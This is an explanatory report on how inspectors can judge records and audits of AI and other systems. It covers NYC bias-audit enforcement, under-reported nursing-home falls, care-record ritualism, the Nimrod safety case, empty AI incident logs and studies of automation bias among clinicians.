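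American employment regulators have long applied a four-fifths rule of thumb to this ratio. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, although it doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. By that standard, 0.84 passes. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

Some tools give scores and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score of the whole sample). This comparison can miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, and applicants would have reason to complain even though the audit was correct.

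A former head teacher or ward manager could do all of this arithmetic. The name "bias audit" may make the document sound more technical than it is.

### One problem or seventeen

The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covers the first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

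The fullest public commentary on the 17 is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They describe problems with the quality of the audit, the independence of the auditor, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

Finding posting problems takes no technical knowledge, since an inspector only has to compare a web page with the list of required contents. Checking independence means finding out who paid the auditor and whether the auditor helped to build the tool, which is ordinary work for a financial investigator. Problems with data and methods vary in how much expertise they require. A careful reader can notice that a summary doesn't explain where the data came from, but judging whether the data were suitable may take a statistician.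 Without a count for each kind of problem, nobody can say exactly how many of the 17 a careful lay reader would have caught, but it was probably well over one.

The department had also written a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and had an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice. According to DLA Piper's account, it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department acknowledged its limited technical capability but did not consistently ask the office whether particular tools fell under the law.

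The complaints system also worked poorly. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls were not logged as complaints about hiring tools, so nobody could have found them later.

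This matters because the department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, and told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The small number of complaints it received is weak evidence of compliance because most of the calls went elsewhere. Its review is weak evidence too, since it found one problem in documents where someone else found 17. Even a perfect helpline would miss many breaches, because an applicant who never got a notice has no obvious way of learning that software rejected them.

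### What six researchers found in 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to read every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages and auditors' websites, and when they found an audit, they looked for others by the same auditor. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They put the results into one dataset and checked each entry against the original. Six people spent hundreds of hours on this and found 44 reports containing 116 audits (one report can cover several tools or jobs).

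Anyone who knows what to look for can see many of the defects they found. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about the knowledge required, not one of their findings.

| Defect | How common | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No date for the tool's first use, although the law requires one | 86% of audits | The list of required contents |
| No sign of which jobs the tool was used for | 62% of audits | Reading |
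| An impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition rules out | 54% of audits | The definition |
| A selection rate that doesn't match the numbers in the same table | Some audits | A calculator |
| Identical results in different employers' reports | Several reports | Two reports side by side |
| Applicants of unknown sex or race | 83% of audits | Reading, then a calculator |
| Test data with no clear relation to real applicants | Some of the 16% of reports that used test data | Some statistics, or a plain question to the auditor |

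The test data are the best argument for involving an expert. One audit used applicant scores generated by a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Neither audit could show much about how the tool treats real people. A reader without programming experience might overlook the name of a random-number function in a methods paragraph, but could still learn that there were no real applicants by asking the auditor who they were.

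Pooled data raise a different problem, because an employer can rely on an audit in which hardly any of the applicants were its own. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Pooling may also explain the identical results. All of these came from audits by DCI Consulting Group, the firm that Timko and Schmidt write for, and nearly all concerned tools from one developer, HireVue. The rules allow pooling, so identical results don't prove wrongdoing. An inspector could still ask the employer how many of its own applicants are in the table.

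Fifty-three per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some companies described their results much more favourably than the data supported. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group was unknown. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' sex or race was missing, and the researchers found no published case of it failing one.

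### Forty applicants of unknown sex

Missing data can change the result of an audit. For example, the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women might also have screened 40 applicants who left the question about sex blank, and selected 5 of them. The published impact ratio excludes all 40, so it stays at 0.84. The next table shows what the true figure could be.

| Who the 40 were | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
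|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 47 of 140 | 0.67 |
| The 5 selected were men, the 35 rejected were women | 55 of 105 | 42 of 135 | 0.59 |
| All men | 55 of 140 | 42 of 100 | 1.07 |

In the last row, women do better than men, whose impact ratio is 0.94. The published audit is therefore consistent with either a clear disadvantage for women or a slight one for men.

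The extreme rows are unlikely, but a less extreme case could also put the women's ratio below 0.8. If about two thirds of the 40 were women, and the tool selected the men and women among them at the same low rate, the ratio would be just under 0.8.

An outsider usually can't draw up this table, because the law requires employers to publish the number of unknown applicants (40 here) but not how many of them the tool selected (5 here). Gerchick and colleagues therefore had to allow for every possibility. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants who might all belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For the women here, that is between 42/140 and 82/140, so with the men's rate held at 0.50, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.17.

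When the researchers applied this method to the real audits that disclosed their missing data, they found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if the unknown applicants had been counted. They accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still a large share.

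An inspector can narrow the range by asking how many of the applicants whose sex is unknown were selected by the tool. In this example, the tool selected 46 per cent of the applicants who gave their sex and 12.5 per cent of those who didn't, and the employer should be able to explain the difference. Perhaps people who skip that question also skip others, and the tool gives them lower scores for the missing answers. Auditors can't fill the gap by guessing people's sex from their names, because the department's rules forbid inferred data.

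### Why silence is not a breach

All of this concerns employers that published something, and few did. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a keen job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

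It is tempting to conclude that most of the other employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody outside the company can know that. An employer with no audit on its website may

- not use such a tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it back because publishing looks risky;
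- send its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have published everything on a page that the students didn't find.

Some of these are breaches and some are legal. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a document doesn't show whether the employer complied.

The third possibility is the most damaging. Under the department's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and only one has to have it audited, depending on how their recruiters use the score. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the rule. The city's own agencies similarly decide which of their AI tools to report, according to City & State. Of the 26 employers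 that answered Wright and colleagues' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. The city could fine a company at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Tools in New York may be that fair, or employers with poor results may not have published their audits.

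The department reviewed only employers that had published audits. It chose all 32 from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and these employers were probably among the more conscientious.

### What the department agreed to change

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training and a record of each complaint from the first call to the outcome. It will consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It also agreed to interview people and ask for demonstrations of the tools, as well as read documents.

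Interviewing staff would probably help most with the question of scope. A recruiter who explains how she chose 12 of 400 applicants to interview will reveal, perhaps without meaning to, whether anyone looks at the applicants the software ranked lowest.

The department refused to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about. It also refused to investigate fully the possible breaches the Comptroller had found, though it may look at some of them. It said its resources confined it mainly to following up complaints. These refusals leave the largest gap open, because the department can hold interviews and see demonstrations only at companies it has some reason to visit.

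The agency's resources have since grown. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

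Results under Local Law 144 itself are harder to find. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller found that such actions were rare and that the department had not followed up to see whether companies fixed the problems. Gibson Dunn's survey *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) covers cases about delivery pay, hotel fees and employment agencies but names none about bias audits. With its own analysts, the department could now do much better reviews, but so far there is more evidence that it has gained this capacity than that it has used it on bias audits.

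### Too little expertise, or too little to enforce?

The poor results may be partly because the city put people who couldn't judge technical work in charge of a technical law. Mayuga's testimony and the department's admission to the Comptroller support this explanation, but it doesn't fit the 17 missed problems well. Staff could have found several of the kinds of problem by reading carefully with a checklist, and the department had a workbook and technical advisers that it didn't use. Staff who lack confidence with a subject may well read less carefully, or assume that a professional auditor has done the calculations correctly. If that happened here, lack of expertise did contribute, though a day's training on what an audit must contain might have fixed most of the problem.

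The other explanation is that the law gave the department little to enforce. Employers decide whether they are covered, no central register of audits exists, and employers don't have to act on a terrible result. Wright and colleagues also read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, finding that the department may look for breaches without waiting for a complaint but rarely did. Despite the law's limits, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches of it.

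Only a small part of what Gerchick and colleagues found wrong seemed to break the rules. Most of the serious weaknesses, such as meaningless test data, pooled results and the use of the median, are legal. A statistician on the department's staff would have spotted these sooner than a lay inspector, but could have done very little about them. A lay inspector could have found most of the breaches that the department could have acted on.

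Expertise would probably have been most useful earlier, when the department wrote the rules. The department chose to set no requirements for test data and wrote the narrow definition of "substantially assist" that exempts so many employers. But it consulted the technology office about the rules, and industry lobbying also influenced the definition, so better advice might not have changed the outcome. Not all legislators elsewhere have copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but relies on notices to applicants and employees and requires no bias audits, as Cunningham and Witt explain.

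Inspectors who enforce general duties may be better placed than New York's department to follow up on an audit's findings, although this is an inference about care from evidence on hiring. In New York, an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.4, change nothing, and still comply with Local Law 144. If an English hospital's own audit showed that its triage software missed more seriously ill women than men, a CQC inspector could ask what the hospital did next without needing a rule about impact ratios, because Regulation 17 already requires the hospital to manage risk.

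## Why can good records accompany poor safety?

New York's consumer department received few complaints about hiring software and saw no evidence of widespread law-breaking, but most of the auditors' test calls had never reached it. Inspectors of hospitals and care homes had the same difficulty long before AI. A low incident count may mean that few incidents happen or that staff record few of them. It is now fairly well known how many serious falls in American nursing homes go unrecorded.

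### The falls that homes left out

American nursing homes that take public money must complete a standard assessment of each resident on arrival, every three months, and when the resident leaves, including for hospital. Staff record whether the resident has fallen and how bad any injury was. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, uses these answers to calculate fall rates, which it publishes on Care Compare, a website that helps families choose a home. Each home therefore supplies the figures the public uses to judge it, and it looks worse if it reports falls honestly.

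The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) checked the homes' answers against hospital claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. Homes write their own assessments, but they don't control what hospitals bill. For HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), investigators used claims from July 2022 to June 2023 to identify admissions for falls that had caused a fracture, a dislocated joint or a serious head injury. They matched each admission to the assessment that the home had to complete when the resident left, and accepted a match only if the two dates were within a day of each other. Then they checked whether the assessment mentioned a fall with major injury.

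HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) found 42,236 falls that caused grave injuries. The homes had failed to report 18,369 of them, or 43 per cent. In the year studied, 1,911 residents died during the hospital stay that followed such a fall.

| Homes or residents | Share of falls missing from the home's assessment |
|---|---|
| Government-owned homes | 33% |
| Non-profit homes | 39% |
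| For-profit homes | 45% |
| Residents who had stayed more than 100 days | 27% |
| Residents who had stayed 100 days or fewer | 54% |
| Homes with one star, the lowest overall rating | 43% |
| Homes with five stars, the highest | 45% |
| Homes with the highest published fall rates (5% or more) | About one third |
| Homes with the lowest published fall rates (0–2%) | Almost two thirds |

Non-reporting also ranged from 21 per cent in South Dakota to 64 per cent in Washington, DC. One large non-profit home in New York State had 13 of these falls and reported three. Its published fall rate was 1.3 per cent, compared with a national average of 3.4 per cent, and it had a five-star rating.

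HHS OIG concluded that low published rates probably result from homes failing to report falls, rather than from having few falls. That may go a little too far. A home where nobody had a serious fall adds nothing to the calculation, so "almost two thirds" describes only the low-rate homes where somebody did fall. Leaving out falls also lowers a home's rate and so moves it into the low-rate group, which explains part of the pattern. The published rate in this comparison covers only long-stay residents, whose falls homes reported more often. Even so, a family looking at a rate of 1.3 per cent can't tell whether the home prevents falls or fails to report them.

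The investigators did not try to find out why the falls were missing. Some managers may have hidden them. In other cases, the home may not have known when the ambulance left that the resident had broken a hip. It should have corrected the assessment once it found out, but someone would have had to remember to reopen the form after the resident had left. An inspector has reason to distrust the number in either case.

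HHS OIG's earlier study of home nursing and care, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, had much the same result. Agencies failed to report 55 per cent of serious falls, and those with the lowest published fall rates again reported them less often than the others.

### How the worse home comes out ahead

Suppose two homes have 100 residents each, and nobody falls more than once.

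| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a serious fall | 10 | 6 |
| Falls the home reports | 3 | 5 |
| Share reported | 30% | 83% |
| True fall rate | 10% | 6% |
| Published fall rate | 3% | 5% |

The published rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of falls that the home reports, so for home A it is 10% × 0.30 = 3%. Home A looks safer, although its residents fall more often. A family would choose home A, and an inspectorate that inspects the homes with the worst figures would visit home B.

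Now suppose home A gets a better manager. She prevents two falls a year and insists that staff report the rest, so the home has eight falls and reports seven. Its published rate rises from 3 to 7 per cent even though the home has become safer. If an inspector marks the home down for this, the manager will learn to report fewer falls.

The solution is to use a record that someone else keeps for another purpose. In November 2025, CMS published specifications for a new falls measure that adds hospital claims to the nursing homes' own assessments. HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations to CMS as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

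American regulators had already made a similar change for staffing. Homes used to state their staffing levels on a form at inspection time, and they now have to submit hours from payroll records. Payrolls contain errors too, but a manager who invents a night nurse would also have to falsify her wage and tax records. An inspector could also check AI-assisted records against payroll. If the care notes for a Sunday night name a carer who wasn't paid for that shift, the home needs to explain the discrepancy.

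### Charts of care that nobody gave

Records can also contain too much. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) draws on three decades of research on nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia. It uses the word "ritualism" for following the accepted procedures of regulation while losing sight of their purpose.

Their best evidence comes from studies that compared charts with the care residents received. Residents who can't move themselves get pressure sores unless somebody turns them regularly. In one study, staff had charted a turn every two hours for 95 per cent of the residents at risk, but observers found that 78 per cent of the residents were not turned even every three hours. Another study covered 779 residents in 30 homes. Among those who could answer researchers' questions reliably, residents with a documented schedule of help with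 going to the toilet reported no more help than residents without one.

A third researcher studied physical restraints, which staff were supposed to untie every two hours so that the resident could move. The research team put an invisible fluorescent mark on the knots. The marks showed that in most cases nobody had untied the knot at the times recorded on the chart. Some inspectors in the 1980s did the same with a felt pen. Braithwaite and colleagues remember an old woman who hid the mark under her hand once she realised the inspector had put it there to help her.

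Not all of this is ordinary dishonesty. Recording a turn sometimes took longer than the turn itself because the chart was in someone else's office. A carer with time for only one has a strong reason to fill in the chart, since it will still be there when the inspector comes.

These studies are old, and most are American, so their percentages are weak evidence about an English care home in 2026. But the pressures on staff remain. Braithwaite and colleagues describe ten types of ritualism, four of which seem likely to appear in records about AI. The right-hand column below is an inference from their definitions.

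| Type | What it means | How it might look with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation ritualism | Getting the documents right and the care wrong | Every AI-written note has a reviewer's initials, and the reviewers don't read the notes |
| Rule ritualism | Writing a rule instead of solving the problem | An AI summary omits a child's allegation, so the local authority adds a paragraph to its AI policy and uses the tool as before |
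| Protocol ritualism | Following the protocol when this makes the outcome worse | A nurse thinks the triage software is wrong about a patient but follows it because the procedure tells her to |
| Technological ritualism | Fixating on a technical fix that misses the problem | A home buys a second AI tool to check the first one's notes, when its trouble is that night staff have no time to see the residents |

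Managers in the American homes usually responded to a bad inspection with rule ritualism. As long as no penalty followed, they tended to accept the criticism without argument, even when they thought it was wrong. They then promised a new policy or a training session, or dismissed somebody they had meant to dismiss anyway. The cause remained, and the problem was often back at a later visit.

Braithwaite and colleagues also considered what now looks like a forerunner of AI care records. A few American homes were trying out handheld computers that could beep when a resident needed turning, alert a supervisor if the carer did nothing, and give inspectors a report without a visit. The researchers saw advantages, such as time stamps that make it riskier to fill in a month of charts in one sitting. But they feared that a hurried carer would press "done" before turning the resident, intending to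 do it in a minute or two, and that many small cheats like this would add up to convincing but false records. Generative AI can also add a paragraph of plausible detail to the false entry, so the carer doesn't have to make it up.

### Why checking the system can replace checking the work

The chapter on ritualism opens with a passage by Michael Power, a British accounting scholar and author of *The Audit Society* (1997). Power argued that a society endangers itself when it invests too heavily in "shallow rituals of verification" and neglects the other ways organisations learn about themselves.

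He argues that an auditor can't watch a year of lessons or operations, so she checks the organisation's system for controlling them. The organisation responds by building systems that are easy to audit, with forms, sign-offs and committees. These may have little to do with how people do the work, but they produce the evidence the auditor wants. The audit then reassures those who asked for it. When something goes badly wrong anyway, people usually demand more auditing.

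Braithwaite and colleagues trace this comfort through the layers of nursing-home regulation. Politicians want to show voters that somebody is holding homes to account, so the head of the agency wants reports that prove it. Inspectors then ask managers for documents, managers ask nurses, and nurses ask care assistants. Everyone in the chain can do what the person above them asked without the resident being turned in bed.

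Power's theory explains a tendency but not how strong it is in any particular place. It can help predict what a provider will choose to record about its AI. A school can easily count the teachers who have finished an AI course, the tools with a completed risk assessment and the days since the last policy review. There is no obvious place on a form for a teacher's impression that AI feedback has made her pupils' essays sound alike, although that may be the most useful thing anyone in the school knows about the tool.

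The mismatch can also work against a provider that is doing well. *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, a case study by Bjelle and Sydnes, two researchers in Norway, describes companies that managed safety mostly through workers' experience, with few formal procedures, while auditors looked mainly at formal documents. By the same reasoning, a care home with a poorly kept AI folder may have a deputy manager who reads every note and knows which residents the tool gets wrong, but an inspector who reads only the folder won't find that out.

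### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to. All 14 people on board died.

Like the GP practice's AI scribe, the Nimrod had a safety case. The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how this document had missed the danger. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40 per cent of the risks in the supposedly completed safety case had not been closed off or properly reduced, including the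 fatal one. The document did not deal with the lack of automatic fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That belief turned the safety case into a tick-box exercise, according to extracts from his findings in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. People who think they already know the answer don't read closely, and a hospital could easily make the same mistake when assessing AI from a developer with a good reputation.

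A lay reader might have counted the unresolved risks and asked why a finished safety case still had so many, even though it would have taken an engineer to work out how fuel could reach the pipe. The military safety cases that Haddon-Cave reviewed also tended to give trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, which a lay reader can see too. An inspector with the hazard log for a GP practice's AI scribe can ask which hazard could kill a patient, and what anyone has done about it since the practice recorded it.

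*Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, likens the Nimrod's safety case to the food-safety plan of a butcher at the centre of a food-poisoning outbreak. The plan mentioned quality awards the butcher did not have, gave physically impossible cooling times for meat, and left out bought-in products, which turned out to be the source of the outbreak. Environmental health officers had inspected the shop and missed all of this. They had the right training, so they most likely checked that there was a plan without considering whether it described that shop.

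### What audits lead organisations to fix

Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases looked at the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had already told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

For a more systematic account, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, went through 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the passages in which investigators wrote about what an audit could have done and did not do. The failures fell into four groups:

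- auditors misjudged how serious a threat was;
- they knew about a problem but did too little as it got worse;
- people were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered;
- the audit concentrated on paperwork rather than operations or critical hazards, or "failed silently" by missing a threat while praising the organisation.

The last group is probably the most dangerous, because managers who have just read a good report have less reason to look for problems. The study can't show how often audits fail, since an audit that prevents an accident leaves no accident report. Hazards are also much easier for investigators to identify after someone has been killed.

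Hutchinson has also studied what audits lead to when no accident has happened. *Audit masquerade* examined 327 corrective actions, which are things organisations were supposed to put right after an audit. It found only a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety, according to the notes to an interview with Hutchinson on The Safety of Work, a podcast by safety researchers. Hutchinson said some audits were very poorly suited to finding out about day-to-day work. When asked whether audits make work safer, he answered "possibly, but it depends".

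A corrective action doesn't have to be physical to be worthwhile, since a clearer emergency procedure might save a life. An inspector can still apply the same test to a provider's response to an AI problem. Suppose a care home's AI tool has put one resident's allergy in another resident's care plan. The home could update its policy, remind all staff to be vigilant and record that they have read the reminder. It would then have three completed actions, but the tool could still make the same mistake. Stopping the tool from filling in allergies would make residents safer, even though the home would have fewer actions to record.

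### How bad news gets lost on the way up

A carer who notices an AI error has to tell somebody before it can be logged, and she may have good reasons not to. In *Culture follows structure*, England's national patient safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), regards staff silence as "a rational adaptation to the environment" rather than a sign of poor values when an organisation lacks the right conditions for speaking up.

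Managers sometimes keep problems out of the records by restricting who can write in them. In one Chicago nursing home, where care staff had no access to the care plans, a nurse told inspectors that the plans were there to show to the state. The inspectors told Braithwaite and colleagues that many homes kept such documents away from care assistants in case the assistants wrote something that got the home into trouble. Without staff access, the plans were useless for planning care.

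Even when a warning reaches senior leaders, other business competes for their attention. In 1998 a review team reported low staffing, declining experience and a feeling of overstretch around the Nimrod. Over the following years, the Defence Logistics Organisation came under heavy pressure to change and to cut its costs by 20 per cent, according to *The Nimrod Review*. Boards also like good news, and NHS Providers' *Culture and problem sensing* warns hospital leaders against taking comfort in getting most things right instead of worrying about the significant minority that go wrong.

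An error log can omit most of the AI errors that staff notice, even if nobody lies. Suppose carers tell their shift leader about seven in ten of the AI errors they notice, shift leaders pass on seven in ten of those, and the manager logs seven in ten of what she hears. The log will then contain about a third of the errors that carers noticed (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) and none of the errors they missed.

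AI may give staff another reason not to report errors. A carer who reports that last night's AI-drafted note described a drink nobody gave is also admitting that she signed the note without reading it. If the home disciplines her for that, staff probably won't report the next error.

### Reading an empty AI incident log

The evidence so far comes from falls, bedsores and aircraft, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because an AI incident log is also a count the provider keeps of its own failures.

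Suppose a care home has used an AI note-taking tool for six months and its incident log is empty. Staff may have missed serious errors, or noticed them and said nothing. Even if the tool made none, the home may have been lucky. If serious errors happen at random, on average once every six months, the chance of a six-month period with none is about 37 per cent. Small homes have this problem with any rare event. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a calculation that a home with 100 residents and a true pressure-sore rate of 5 per cent could easily record anything from 1 to 11 per cent.

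An inspector can narrow down the explanations by looking in places where AI errors leave traces under other names.

- Complaints: families rarely write that the AI made a mistake. A daughter may write that the notes describe her father enjoying his lunch on a day when he was in hospital. The inspector has to read the complaints, since a search for "AI" would not find that one.
- Corrected records: many record systems keep earlier versions of a note. A correction made the next day, after somebody had already signed the note, shows that an error got past the first check.
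- Help-desk tickets: a carer who would never fill in an incident form may well ask the IT contractor why the tool keeps mixing up two residents called Joan.
- Staff accounts: "What did it last get wrong?" is a better question than "Have there been any incidents?", because it assumes that errors are normal. Night staff and agency staff are worth asking too, as they have usually had less chance to learn the official answer.

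The next table gives the likeliest reading of the log once the inspector has looked at these other sources.

| Incident log | Other sources | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Several errors that harmed somebody or could have | Staff notice errors and don't log them |
| Empty | No errors, and staff can't say how they would notice one | Nobody is looking |
| Empty | No serious errors, and staff can describe small ones they caught | The tool may be working well, or staff may use it very little |
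| A dozen entries | Mostly the same errors as in the log | Reporting works, so the inspector can ask what the home changed |

The inspector can also do a small version of the falls study. Suppose another home has six entries in its log. She goes through the corrected notes and help-desk tickets and finds ten errors that staff should have logged under the home's own rules. Two of the ten are in the log, so staff seem to log about a fifth of such errors. Six entries would then suggest roughly 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 errors in all.

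This is a rough estimate from small numbers, and it is probably too low. An alarming error is more likely than a minor one to appear in both a ticket and the log, which makes the log look more complete than it is. Errors that nobody noticed appear in neither. But the inspector doesn't need an exact total, because eight unlogged errors are enough to show that the manager can't use her log to judge whether the tool is safe.

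She should first agree with the manager what belongs in the log. A misspelt name probably doesn't, and if a home logged every typing error, the serious entries would be hard to find. She should also avoid praising the home with the empty log and criticising the one with a dozen honest entries, because that would repeat the mistake of the family that chose home A.

### Why records still matter

Inspectors still have reason to read records as well as watch people work. Even in the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He wanted the ministry to make them shorter and easier to understand, and to write them in-house with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because a writer who sets out to describe risks is less likely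 to assume that the aircraft is safe.

Evidence that records are unreliable also depends on other records. The inspector general could identify 18,369 missing falls only because homes had to complete an assessment each time a resident went into hospital, and because hospitals kept their own accounts of the injuries. Even a false chart has some value, because it gives an inspector a claim to test. If a carer writes that she untied a knot at two o'clock, an inspector who had marked the knot with a felt pen can check whether she did.

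After an accident involving AI, the records may be the only way to find out what happened. Suppose a care home's notes say a resident drank well all week, but on Saturday she goes into hospital with dehydration. To learn from this, the home needs to know whether the carer said "drank well", whether the AI tool added it, and whether anyone changed the draft before signing. It can find out if it has kept the original draft, the signed version and the times of both. If it has kept only the final note, the carer and the developer can blame each other with no way to settle the matter.

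Every extra record has drawbacks, however. Braithwaite and colleagues suggest asking, before adding a new procedure, whether it will take staff away from more useful work and what resources it will take to detect people who fake it. By that test, a form on which carers certify that they have reviewed each AI note does poorly, because it takes time on every shift and a tired carer can tick it without looking. The drafts and edit times do better, because the software can save them automatically without taking time away from the residents.

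## How can an inspector tell whether staff check what the AI produces?

Inspectors need saved drafts and edit times to check for human oversight, which almost every guideline on AI includes. Neither a policy nor a signature can prove that this oversight happens. A signature looks the same whether the carer read the note closely, skimmed it or never opened it.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer recommends and disregard evidence against it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention. If they are right, it can affect conscientious people as well as lazy ones.

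Training doesn't reliably prevent staff from accepting AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That half averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop was probably steeper in the three with errors. About 70 per cent of each group chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

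Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Seeing the AI answer raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder.

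A run of good outputs probably makes people check less carefully too. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly. Every group started with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy.

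A heavy workload may make errors worse when staff accept wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of them, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

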